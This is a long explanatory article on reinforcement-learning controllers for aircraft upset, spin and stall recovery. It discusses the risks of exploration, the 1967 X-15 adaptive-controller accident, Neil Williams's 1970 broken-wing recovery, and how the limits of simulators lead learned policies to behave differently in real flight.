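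Military pilots already knew this manoeuvre. The U.S. Navy's instruction page *Unusual Attitudes/Recoveries*, dated January 2000, covers the same situation for students on the T-45, another jet trainer. If the nose is high and the airspeed is at least 150 knots, the student rolls inverted towards the nearest horizon, pulls the nose down to it under positive g, and rolls upright once the speed is right. Aerobatic pilots who fly loops and half rolls for fun would recognise it too.

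The Navy also teaches students when not to roll inverted. According to the U.S. Navy's *Familiarization Flight Procedures*, a student who is upright and flying below 150 knots should keep the ailerons and rudder neutral and push the nose over gently, because badly coordinated aileron and rudder at low speed can make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. Airline pilots are taught to begin a nose-high, wings-level recovery with nose-down elevator, using up to full deflection if needed, according to the industry's training aid as reproduced by the training company APS. A policy that has learned to roll inverted in a jet trainer would therefore need airspeed as an input, and it would be a poor model for an airliner.

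Even when a policy only rediscovers a known manoeuvre, the result suggests that it found a real feature of how aeroplanes fly rather than a fault in the simulator. A button that flies the Navy's recovery correctly could also help a pilot who knows the drill but can't carry it out, even if the manoeuvre is decades old. The FAA warns that upsets sometimes call for counterintuitive control movements when panic and disorientation make it hardest to think.

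### Stopping a flat spin

In a January 2026 study, Sayyed and colleagues took on a harder problem. Their simulated F-18 research aircraft starts in a developed flat spin. Its angle of attack is about 71 degrees, and it is falling almost vertically at 208 feet per second while yawing at about 84 degrees per second. It spins for 30 seconds before the policy takes over at roughly 8,500 feet.

After 6,000 training episodes, the policy stopped the rotation and brought the angle of attack to its target of about 17 degrees. The aircraft lost around 4,000 feet during the recovery. Sayyed and colleagues compared the policy with a sliding mode controller, a conventional design that drives an aircraft's state onto a chosen path and switches its commands to keep it there. They judged the policy satisfactory by comparison and said that it acted early, whereas conventional controllers mostly react.

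The policy also moved the control surfaces rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. On a real aircraft this would wear out the actuators, and they might not be able to keep up. Sayyed and colleagues trace the chattering to their reward, which has no penalty for sudden changes of command, and they suggest adding one. Demir and colleagues had the same problem with their first reward and solved it by adding such a penalty, but they then had to stop it from discouraging action altogether.

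Other gaps in the reward matter more. It includes no target for speed or flight path, though Sayyed and colleagues expect both to settle once the rotation stops, provided that the throttle does not change. It also includes nothing for saving height, although the height available limits how long a pilot has to recover from a spin. The penalties for rotation favour a quick recovery, which usually saves height, but the reward does not directly favour the recovery that loses the least.

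The throttle stayed fixed throughout. This simplified the problem, but it meant the policy could neither reduce power to idle, which is the first step of the pilot's drill, nor find a better use for the engine. Sayyed and colleagues suggest that learning can produce recoveries quite unlike those of automatic controllers, but they do not compare this policy's control movements with the drill, so it is unclear whether the policy found a new recovery or a jittery version of the drill.

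They also claim that the policy generalises to upsets it did not meet in training, but their tests do not support this. They give one starting state for the spin and show one recovery from it. The program practised with target angles of attack from −5 to 40 degrees, but this varies the state the aircraft should reach, not the kind of upset it starts in. A policy could do well on this test by learning one sequence of control movements that suits one spin.

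To support the claim, researchers would need to train a policy on one collection of upsets, test it on another and report how often it failed. Some groups have at least built a collection. For *Aircraft Upset Recovery Strategy and Pilot Assistance System Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers at Beihang University and the Chinese Flight Test Establishment ran 2,000 simulated flights of an airliner, with random heights, speeds and stick movements that pushed it towards an upset. They sampled five moments from each flight and kept the 4,196 of those 10,000 states that counted as upsets. Each training episode started from a state drawn at random from that set, and the policy chose among 27 combinations of small changes to the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Demir and colleagues report that another group ran about 100,000 tests of a learned recovery on the NASA airliner model that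 Crespo and colleagues had used. A broad set of starting states makes it much harder for a policy to succeed by memorising one recovery, but it cannot show that the simulator is right.

### What would count as a new manoeuvre

People who call a learned recovery "unusual" may mean that it is new to the controller's designers, who neither specified nor expected it. They may mean that it is new to pilots, and that no manual describes it and no instructor teaches it. Or they may mean that it is new to everyone, and that no engineer has even worked it out on paper.

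The Hürjet policy's inverted recovery was at most new to its designers. It may not have been new even to them, because they worked with aviation experts, and some of them probably knew a manoeuvre that is taught to Navy students. It was still a discovery, though a modest one, because the designers did not write the manoeuvre into the controller. They set a limit on negative g, and the program learned to recover within it.

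A better candidate comes from work on deep stalls, where the aircraft settles at a very high angle of attack. The elevator has then lost much of its effect, so pushing the nose down may not work. *Application of Reinforcement Learning in Deep-Stall Recovery* (2025), by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, describes a policy that escapes by flying a loop, which is not an obvious manoeuvre for a wing that has already stalled. But the researchers first mapped the aircraft's steady states mathematically, along with the motions that lead towards and away from them, and built that knowledge into the reward. Without it, the program brought the angle of attack down but left the aircraft uncontrollable. The loop therefore came from practice guided by a good deal of human analysis, all in simulation.

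None of these studies was designed to test whether a manoeuvre was new. Before training, designers could list the recoveries they expect. Afterwards, they could show the learned manoeuvre to test pilots, search the manuals for it, and check whether a conventional optimiser also finds it. These checks would take little work compared with the training, and they would replace a vague claim of creativity with one that other people could check.

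Pilots have flown the Navy's recovery many times in real aircraft, but a manoeuvre that nobody has flown is supported only by simulation, and models of stalled flight are often inaccurate. The more original a recovery is, the more testing it needs before anyone should rely on it.

### A human example from 1970

On 3 June 1970 Neil Williams, a British aerobatic champion and test pilot, was practising for the world championships at Hullavington in Wiltshire. As he pulled out of a dive at 5 g, about 1,000 feet up, he heard a loud bang. The left wing had begun to fold upwards. His recovery is well documented and is probably the best-known example of a pilot inventing one in flight.

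Williams's *Zlin wing Structural Failure Report*, published in Flight International about two weeks later, describes the normal remedies he tried. He closed the throttle to reduce the load, and the nose dropped. He applied full power, which made no difference. Full right aileron and rudder did not stop the roll to the left, and pulling the stick back made things worse. At about 300 feet, the fuselage was banked 90 degrees and he had lost control.

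Then he remembered a report from Bulgaria. A bolt at the top of a wing had failed on another Zlin while it was flying under negative g. That aircraft had accidentally flicked upright, positive g had moved the wing back into place, and the pilot had landed. Williams guessed that a bolt at the bottom of his own wing had broken, and that negative g might push the wing back. He centred the rudder, rolled left, towards the broken wing, and pushed the stick forward. The wing snapped back into position and the aeroplane climbed away inverted.

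The mechanics support his reasoning. In normal flight, lift bends the wings upwards, stretching the bottom of the structure and squeezing the top. Once the bottom has broken, nothing stops the wing from folding up. Under negative g, the load reverses and presses the broken parts together, which they can still resist even though they can no longer resist stretching.

Williams was wrong about the bolt. The official finding, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Zlín 526A Akrobat G-AWAR, Wednesday 3 June 1970*, was a fatigue failure in the lower boom of the main spar, the beam that carries the wing's load. The manufacturer examined 100 other aircraft and found cracks in the same place in two of them. Williams's remedy still worked because the boom, like the bolt, was on the underside of the wing.

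He still had to land. He climbed and tried rolling left to upright, but the wing started to fold again, so he went back to inverted flight. This was trial and error in a real aircraft, at a height where he could undo the mistake. He then flew the approach inverted, levelled off just above the grass, rolled upright at the last moment and slid along on the aircraft's belly. The aeroplane was a write-off, but he was unhurt.

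*The Day The Wing Fell Off*, by a pilot who watched from the control tower, confirms the folding wing, the roll to inverted and the landing. It differs from Williams's published account on why the engine stopped after the wing snapped back. Williams thinks he may have knocked the fuel cock off when the jolt threw him about the cockpit, but the eyewitness quotes him as saying he turned the fuel off because he expected to crash. The British accident investigators' entry for their official report, AAIB's *15/1971 G-AWAR, 3 June 1970* (2014), confirms the date, the place and the aircraft.

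Williams routinely flew inverted, but using inverted flight to hold a broken wing in place was new. He got the idea by reversing something he had heard about. He worked out what to do from the cause he suspected, and had time for one attempt. A learning program would have to find the same answer through practice, which it could do only if the simulator included the right failure.

That would take a lot of preparation. Sayyed and colleagues' equations, for example, describe a rigid aircraft, whose wing cannot fold. Engineers would have to add a hinge at the break, make it open under positive load and close under negative load, and calculate the airflow over a half-folded wing. They would also need to model the control rods, because Williams realised afterwards that the folding wing had pulled its own aileron down, so that applying right aileron made the roll to the left worse. The policy would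 need some measurement of the wing's position, which Williams could see from the cockpit. Williams still had to land after reaching level flight, so the training episodes would have to continue to the ground.

With all this in place, the program might well learn to roll left and push. The combination is simple, and random exploration would probably come across it in thousands of episodes. Demir and colleagues' reward would give the program about three quarters of the maximum for flying level upside down, which is high enough. But their rule that ends the episode at −2 g could stop the program from learning the manoeuvre, because the eyewitness thought the wing snapped back under "a few negative gs".

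## Why is exploration so dangerous in flight?

Neil Williams tried one untested control movement at about 300 feet, and he had a reason to think it would work. A program that explores usually tries actions without such a reason, and the standard rules for choosing those actions don't account for whether the aircraft will survive.

### How a program picks an untried action

The simplest way to explore is to act at random. The ε-greedy method usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability ε, say 5 per cent, it picks any action at random. Programs that adjust the control surfaces continuously often add a small random error to each command instead. In a stalled aeroplane, these methods are as likely to add a pull on the stick, which can deepen the stall, as a push.

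Another rule is optimism. The program assumes that an action it has hardly tried will earn the highest possible reward, so it tries that action. If the reward turns out to be smaller, the program lowers its estimate. This covers the options more systematically than choosing at random. But a program that has never pushed the stick fully forward at 200 feet will give that action the highest estimate, and will lower that estimate only after the aircraft has hit the ground.

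Both rules lead the program to try actions because it knows little about them. If it has tried neither, they don't distinguish a small rudder movement at 10,000 feet from full rudder just above stall speed at 300 feet. A pilot would know from general knowledge of aeroplanes that the second is far more dangerous. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) points out that a program without such knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. A penalty for crashing therefore has no effect on the program's behaviour until it has crashed.

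Random errors tend to cancel out. In Sayyed and colleagues' simulation, each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so one random pull hardly moves the aeroplane, and the next random command may well be a push. For the same reason, independent random errors are unlikely to produce a spin recovery, in which the pilot has to hold full opposite rudder until the rotation stops.

Some methods therefore commit to a plan for longer. One is Thompson sampling, which is among the methods reviewed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). The program keeps a list of possible models of the world, with a probability for each. It draws one model at random according to those probabilities and acts for a while as if that model were true.

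Suppose that in one model pulling the stick back always raises the aeroplane, and that in another it does so only below the critical angle of attack. Data from normal flight fit both models equally well, so the program cannot rule out the first. If it draws that model during a stall, it will keep pulling the stick back, perhaps until the aeroplane hits the ground. A coherent plan based on a wrong model can therefore do more harm than random errors, because every command pushes the aircraft in the same wrong direction.

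### A crash has no way out

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that a program following a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. In such an environment, the program can recover from any mistake and loses only time and reward.

A crash breaks the assumption of ergodicity because no sequence of commands will get a wreck flying again. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the common one that random noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the real noise differs, but one that relies on ergodicity can fail catastrophically because the assumption rules out catastrophes. Assuming ergodicity does little harm in a simulator, where the software can start a new flight after every crash.

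In real flight, an aircraft usually becomes impossible to save before it crashes. Sayyed and colleagues' simulated F-18 fell at 208 feet per second in a flat spin and needed around 4,000 feet to recover. Their policy could save the aircraft if the spin began at 8,500 feet, but not if it began at 3,000. From 3,000 feet, the aircraft would stay in the air for about 14 more seconds. Its rotation might slow and its rewards improve during that time, because the reward in that study leaves out height.

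### One fatal trial in a thousand

Even a small risk adds up over the amount of practice that these programs need. Suppose that one trial in a thousand destroys the aircraft, and that the risk is the same every time. The chance of surviving 6,000 trials, the number of episodes in Sayyed and colleagues' study, is

0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 per cent. The chance of survival falls to one half after 693 trials. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing all 6,000, the risk per trial would have to be about one in 600,000.

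If the test team could replace every aircraft it lost, it could expect to lose about six over the 6,000 episodes. Those episodes amount to at most 333 hours of flying, so six losses would be a rate of at least 1,800 per 100,000 hours. The FAA's preliminary rate for fatal accidents in US general aviation is 0.61 per 100,000 hours.

Treating the risk as constant is a simplification. The risk should fall as the policy improves, but the aircraft first has to survive the early trials, when the policy is least trained. The risk may also rise later if the program tries bolder manoeuvres.

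### Why endless curiosity ends badly

Cohen and colleagues take the same arithmetic to its limit. They study agents, meaning programs that choose actions and receive rewards, with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In the strong form, the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current situation, in any environment a computer could simulate. This is a modest guarantee, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

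Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof's main premise about the real environment is that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this premise "No Heaven".

Suppose the agent permanently stops trying some sequence of actions, such as holding the stick fully forward for ten seconds whenever it is below 500 feet. Imagine a second world that matches the real one in everything the agent has experienced, except that one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the guarantee has to hold there too. But the agent would miss that reward by never trying again, so the guarantee would fail. An agent with the guarantee therefore has to keep trying every computable way of acting in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

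If one of those ways of acting has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself, such as one whose aircraft never leaves the ground again, would have lost much of its normal ability to act.

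One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. In the proof's terms, he gave up asymptotic optimality to stay alive.

A program can also choose to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can collect a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action. The second action yields nothing until some unknown time and then yields 1 at every step, or it may never yield anything. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of one in four to the second action already yielding a reward, so trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never yielding a reward rises to about 99 per cent. Another attempt is then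 worth less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring and would miss a reward that began at step 200.

None of this shows that a program learning to recover from stalls must crash. The proof concerns an agent that acts forever in a world that never restarts, but a simulator restarts after every episode, and engineers can freeze the program's policy when training ends. Engineers also don't need a guarantee for every world a computer could simulate, because aerodynamics rules out worlds where the tenth dive into the ground brings endless reward. Since the result concerns unlimited time, it gives no estimate of how many trials the aircraft would survive.

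Even the "No Heaven" premise can fail in flight. Demir and colleagues' reward is highest in steady level flight, so an aircraft that could fly level forever would earn nearly the maximum forever. This offers less protection than it seems to, because Cohen and colleagues found that the three leading agents with such a guarantee try everything whether or not the premise holds.

The result matters most for online learning, where training has no planned end and nobody can reset the environment. A designer can't promise both that such a controller will eventually find the best behaviour in any environment and that it will stay safe and capable while learning. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor, who should be a pilot if the task is flying. The Stanford team had already done something similar with its model helicopters.

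### What extra risk bought in a simulated helicopter

The trade-off is less absolute in finite experiments. Before neural networks became the usual choice, García and Fernández measured how many crashes a program needed to learn to hover a simulated helicopter in wind. The program first copied a safe but mediocre controller by storing tens of thousands of examples of the controller's commands in different states. It then practised by adding random errors to the stored commands. A single number, σ, set the typical size of the errors. Whenever the helicopter reached a state unlike any in the store, the original controller took over.

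The simulator recorded a crash if the helicopter strayed more than 20 metres from its target, moved faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, rotated faster than two turns per second, or tilted more than 30 degrees from the intended attitude. Rewards were negative, so the table gives them as penalties. Each setting ran ten times, for 5,000 episodes each time, and the penalties are averages that include the training episodes.

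| Size of random errors (σ) | Crashes | Average penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.00009 | None | More than 36,000 |
| 0.0009 | None | About 36,000 |
| 0.009 | A low number | About 15,000 |
| 0.09 | More | No improvement |

The copied controller started with a penalty of about 85,000. The program could improve a good deal without crashing, but it had to accept some crashes to cut the remaining penalty by more than half. Beyond that point, larger errors caused more crashes and brought no further benefit. The pattern was similar when a program learned to park a simulated car. The setting with the highest reward averaged 79 collisions in 500 attempts, while a setting with no collisions improved only slightly on the original controller.

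García and Fernández also tested two rival methods on the helicopter. An evolutionary method, which had won a helicopter-control competition in 2009, hovered slightly better but crashed significantly more often, always early in training. The other method was designed to estimate the probability of a crash from each state and avoid high-risk states. Learning those probabilities required about 3,000 episodes and repeated crashes.

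Upset recovery would probably be harder for all these programs. García and Fernández found that the number of crashes depended on how close the familiar states were to the crash limits. A hovering helicopter stays far from those limits, but an aircraft in an upset may start very close to them. Any bank steep enough to count as an upset under ICAO's criteria would have counted as a crash in this simulator. Their method also assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, but near the critical angle of attack, one more degree can cause a stall instead of adding lift.

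In the parking task, García and Fernández also tripled the random disturbance to the steering and switched off deliberate exploration. The previously safe policy then hit the wall repeatedly. An aircraft in strong turbulence could have the same problem, because rough air can carry it into unfamiliar states even if the controller isn't exploring.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

A controller that adjusted itself in flight has already been part of the chain of events behind a fatal accident. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that could fly to the edge of space, and one of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

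The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error in the aircraft's rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Its designers therefore did not need an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The system did not use reinforcement learning, as it had no reward to maximise and no manoeuvres to discover. The closest it came to exploration was approaching the limit of stability to find it.

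The adaptive control system on one X-15 usually worked well. Over 65 flights, only two lasting faults affected its performance, and pilots found the aircraft much easier to handle outside the atmosphere and during reentry than the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large commands had saturated the electronics, which hid the small oscillation that the system used to judge its gain. The gain rose too high, and the control surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, this oscillation in pitch left them unable to control roll.

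On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams, an Air Force test pilot, took this aircraft up on his seventh X-15 flight. A minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr write in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers.

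As he climbed, Adams rocked the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon, and the nose began to drift to the right. NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a short biography, gives the error as 15 degrees at the top of the climb, 266,000 feet up. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading and told him he was in "real good shape". Soon the aircraft was descending sideways. At 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound, it entered a spin, and nobody had a recommended way to recover from a spin at that speed.

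The aircraft nevertheless came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, through some combination of Adams's control movements and the aircraft's own stability. It was now in an inverted dive, and NASA judges that he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate. The pitch gain had to fall as the air got denser, but the oscillation prevented the system from reducing it. The control surfaces swung at their maximum rate, and the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, after loads of more than 15 g in both directions.

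The adaptive controller therefore contributed most clearly to the accident after the spin. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from oscillations that the controller caused. It also contributed, to a lesser extent, before the spin, because its design allowed a fault in the control system to interfere with the pilot's own control. They conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance.

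The pilot's share of the blame for the spin is harder to settle. The original accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. His main attitude display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues think he mistook the occasionally used mode for the normal one when he took manual control of the thrusters. They also say that he forgot to switch off the MH-96 at that point, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillations. But they found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and they mainly blame the aircraft's design and ground control's failure to alert him. If the controllers had called off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The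 X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise argue that electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected Adams's decisions.

The accident is better evidence about adapting in flight than about exploration, since the MH-96 was not meant to try anything new. The controller had worked across an enormous range of speeds and heights, but after the spin it could no longer adjust itself correctly. NASA links this to the same kind of saturation that occurred on the two earlier flights. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes a newer adaptive design that accounts for the limits on how far control surfaces can move. A controller that learns in flight would also depend on signals that violent motion can corrupt, as happened when hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer on MAVLab's racing drone past its limit.

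## How well can a simulator stand in for real failures?

Most teams avoid the danger of exploration by letting the program crash a simulated aircraft instead of a real one. The program then learns to fly the simulated aircraft, which behaves much like the real one in normal flight but much less so after a stall.

### How a simulator computes motion

A flight simulator repeats one short calculation many times a second. It starts from the aircraft's current state and looks up coefficients in aerodynamic tables, which engineers have filled in from measurements. A coefficient relates a force to the aircraft's speed and size. For lift, the relation is

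lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × C_L

where C_L is the lift coefficient. The simulator treats drag, side force and the turning effects in roll, pitch and yaw in a similar way. It then adds thrust and gravity and works out how fast the aircraft is accelerating and how fast its rotation is changing. Finally, it multiplies these by a short time step, adds the results to the current speed and rotation, updates the position and attitude, and starts again.

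Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, give the formulas for a simulated F-18. The lift coefficient has three parts:

C_L = C_L0 + C_Lq × (q × c / 2V) + C_Lδe × δe

The first part depends on the angle of attack. The second adds the effect of pitching at a rate q, where c is the wing's average width from front to back and V is the speed. The third adds the effect of moving the elevator by an angle δe. The tables cover angles of attack from −15 to 90 degrees, including the angle of about 71 degrees in the flat spin from which Sayyed and colleagues' policy recovered.

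Small errors in the tables can quickly produce large errors in the simulated motion. Suppose a table leaves out a roll acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared. The error in the bank angle is ½ × 5 × t², which is 2.5 degrees after one second and 40 degrees after four. In normal flight this hardly matters because a small aileron movement corrects the drift, but after a stall the ailerons may be too weak to correct it.

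### Why the tables are weakest after a stall

Below the critical angle of attack, air flows smoothly over the wing, and a simulator can predict the lift well from a table. Beyond that angle, the air separates from the upper surface and breaks into eddies that change from moment to moment, so a lift value in the table is at best an average.

Separated airflow also depends on what the wing was doing a moment earlier. If the wing pitches up quickly, the air can stay attached beyond the critical angle for a short time. Once the air has separated, the wing usually has to return to a smaller angle before it attaches again. A wing at 16 degrees might therefore produce much more lift when its angle is increasing than when it is decreasing, an effect called hysteresis. Sayyed and Sinha mention hysteresis among the difficulties of flight at high angles of attack. But their formula uses only the present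 angle of attack, pitch rate and elevator position, so apart from the correction for pitch rate it gives the same lift in both cases.

The two wings of a real aircraft can also stall differently, and often one drops. In Sayyed and Sinha's formula for roll, every term is a multiple of the sideslip, a rotation rate or a control deflection, so if all of these are zero, the simulated aircraft stalls with its wings level. The FAA explains in the preamble to its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) that an aircraft responds differently from one stall to the next, partly because its surfaces and their rigging change with use. Leaving out these differences between the wings is a serious omission for anyone studying how spins begin.

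### Where the data come from

Engineers fill most of the tables from wind-tunnel tests. They hold a model at a series of angles and measure the forces on it, then move it on a rig to measure the effects of rotation. The tunnel walls disturb the air, and no test programme covers every combination of angles and rotation rates. *AirSTAR*, by Jordan, Foster and colleagues, plots the angle of attack and sideslip of an airliner during a real loss-of-control accident. The aircraft left the normal flight envelope and then went beyond the range of the wind-tunnel data, where engineers can only extrapolate.

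NASA built AirSTAR, a remotely piloted model airliner with two small turbine engines, to study this kind of flight. Its wingspan is 82 inches, 5.5 per cent of full size. A model with the right shape but the wrong weight would not move like the airliner, so the team calculated the weight it needed:

model weight = K³ × (air density around the model / air density around the airliner) × airliner's weight

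With a scale factor of K = 0.055, a 49.6-pound model flying at 1,000 feet represents a 200,000-pound airliner at 13,000 feet. The model flies at 75 miles per hour to represent 320, and it responds about 4.25 times as fast as the airliner. Its weight distribution and the speed of its control surfaces also have to be scaled to match. A safety pilot on the ground can take over at any time.

Air flows differently around small wings and large ones, and adjusting a scale model's weight can't correct for that. Jordan and colleagues expect the difference to matter in gentle flight, but perhaps much less once the air has separated from the wing. A scale model may therefore represent a deep stall better than ordinary cruise. It predicts the start of the stall less accurately, because small wings usually stall at a smaller angle to the oncoming air.

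Test crews also stall full-size airliners, but they avoid going far beyond the stall. Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, told the FAA that crews can fly hazardous full stalls only with extra safety equipment such as a tail parachute. But opening the parachute changes the recovery that the simulator needs to reproduce.

Better models are still possible. In *Simulation Study of a Commercial Transport Airplane During Stall and Post-Stall Flight* (2004), pilots compared a standard training simulator for a twin-engine jet with a version that had a better aerodynamic model at high angles of attack. Their comments and an early comparison with flight-test data favoured the improved version.

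### What regulators require for training pilots

US regulators used to check mainly that a training simulator stalled at the right speed. Since 2016, they have required simulators used for full-stall training to model flight up to at least 10 degrees beyond the stall angle.

The simulator maker CAE objected that simulating flight 10 degrees past the stall might be unnecessary, because a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle of attack at once. The NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, replied that aircraft in the accidents and incidents it had studied typically went about 10 degrees past the stall. Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed in 2009, went 13 degrees past it and rolled steeply one way and then the other. The FAA kept the figure at 10, reasoning that instructors should stop an exercise before it gets that far. A program that learns by trial and error has no instructor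 to stop it, so it will often go further.

A simulator used for full-stall training must reproduce effects such as weaker controls, uncommanded rolling, buffeting and apparent randomness, according to the FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Full Stall Training Tasks* (2018). A pilot who has experience stalling the simulated aircraft or a closely related one normally has to check the simulator's stall behaviour, and the operator must declare the range of angles over which the model is valid. Since 12 March 2019, airlines have needed a simulator approved to this standard for full-stall training.

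The FAA did not require simulators to match the real aircraft exactly beyond the stall, because it concluded that stalled flight is too sensitive to its starting conditions, and too dangerous to measure, for that to be a reasonable goal. In its example, it doesn't matter whether the simulated aircraft rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right, as long as the pilot reduces the angle of attack before responding to the roll.

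This reasoning is sound for pilots because an instructor has already taught them the right technique, and they use the simulator to practise it. A learning program gets its technique from the simulator. If the simulated aircraft always rolls 10 degrees left, the program may learn to apply right aileron at a fixed moment, which would worsen the roll in an aircraft that rolled right. A simulator good enough to train pilots may therefore be inadequate for training a program.

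### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Some policies benefit from a simulator's errors more than others:

simulated reward = real reward + error

The simulator's error depends on how the policy flies. Suppose one recovery would earn 60 points both in the simulator and in the air. Another would earn 70 in the simulator but 40 in the air, because the simulator's tables overstate how well the elevator works in a deep stall. Training will favour the second recovery because only the simulated score counts. A longer search tries more policies, so it has more chances to find one that scores too high in the simulator.

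*Improvements in learning to control perched landings* (2022), by Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues at the University of Bristol, documents a likely case in real flight. The researchers trained policies to land a small foam aeroplane as a bird lands on a perch, by pitching up into a deliberate stall to lose speed. Each policy controlled the elevator and the wings, which could sweep forwards and backwards in flight, and practised about a million landings in a simulator based on wind-tunnel data. A perfect landing would earn a reward of about 0.99, and the reward was close to zero unless the position, pitch and speed were all nearly right.

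One policy was trained with extra variations in the simulator, including noisy sensors, delays and different starting speeds. It swept the wings forwards and pitched up early, and in simulation it did better than the baseline policy, which was trained without these variations. In many of its real flights, the aircraft lost lift and dropped almost vertically, short of the target. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the aircraft probably stalled too soon because their simulator lacked some of the real aerodynamics. The baseline policy dived first and pitched up later, which may have been more forgiving.

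The table compares simulated and real rewards. On the first day of testing, the wind kept changing direction and gusted to about 5 metres per second. On the second day, it blew steadily at 5 metres per second, with gusts up to 8. The simulated rewards for headwinds of 4 and 6 metres per second are therefore the fairest to compare with the real ones.

| Policy and day | Simulated reward, 4 m/s wind | Simulated reward, 6 m/s wind | Real reward | Average miss in flight |
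|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, day 1 | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 15.7 m |
| Extra variation, day 1 | 0.135 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 19.0 m |
| Baseline, day 2 | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 20.8 m |
| Extra variation, larger network, short memory, better training settings, day 2 | 0.222 | 0.090 | 0.044 | 14.6 m |
| The same, with airspeed as an input, day 2 | 0.243 | 0.094 | 0.036 | 20.8 m |

The real-world average of 0.011 on the first day comes mostly from a single attempt that scored 0.248. Without it, the average is about 0.001, well below the baseline. The shifting wind may partly explain the low scores, because the policies had trained only with headwinds.

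On the second day, both new policies beat the baseline, as the simulator had predicted. The one without airspeed as an input also dived first and pitched up later, but 15 of its 23 attempts still scored less than 0.01. The simulator was therefore some help in choosing between policies, but the team learned which policy would stall early only by flying them, because the simulator's scores had not shown it.

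A policy can also meet situations that its training episodes never reached. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small aeroplane learned to intercept a target in a simulator, where each episode ended at the interception. In real flight the aeroplane carried on past an imaginary target and, in three of six flights, manoeuvred violently to get it back in view. Demir and colleagues' upset-recovery policy could have a similar problem, because every training episode ended if the load factor fell below −2. If turbulence pushed the real aircraft past that limit, the policy would have had no training in how to recover.

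### Varying the simulator

The most common remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers choose a range for each quantity the simulator may have wrong, such as drag. At the start of every episode, the program draws new values from those ranges, so the policy practises on a slightly different aircraft each time. Training maximises the average reward over all these aircraft. A trick that works in only one version of the simulator earns little on average, so the policy is less likely to learn it.

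Delays are among the most important things to vary. A policy trained without delays learns to act as if each command takes effect at once. In a real aircraft, it will keep correcting an error that its last command is already fixing, and the aircraft may start to oscillate. To simulate delays, Han and colleagues, whose drone flew upside down through gates, replaced each command with the average of the policy's outputs over an 80-millisecond window. The window ended 4 to 36 milliseconds in the past, and they varied that delay during training.

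In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a learned controller held a commanded attitude in real flights of a small flying-wing drone. Training with simulated delays and varied dynamics was crucial to its success. Timing was also a problem in the interceptor's early flights, when its policy received 10 to 20 new measurements a second but had trained with 40 to 50.

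Adding variation to training usually lowers performance somewhat. In Fletcher and colleagues' simulations, policies trained with extra noise generally scored lower under the simpler conditions than policies trained without it, but higher under the noisy ones. Very wide ranges of variation can make a policy too cautious to fly well.

A more basic weakness is that randomisation protects only against errors in the quantities somebody thought to vary. The Bristol policy that stalled early had trained with varied winds, delays and sensor noise, but always with the same aerodynamic tables. Fletcher and colleagues suggest varying the tables too. That might not be enough, because raising or lowering the lift by 20 per cent does not produce hysteresis or make one wing drop. Engineers would have to add these effects to the simulator separately.

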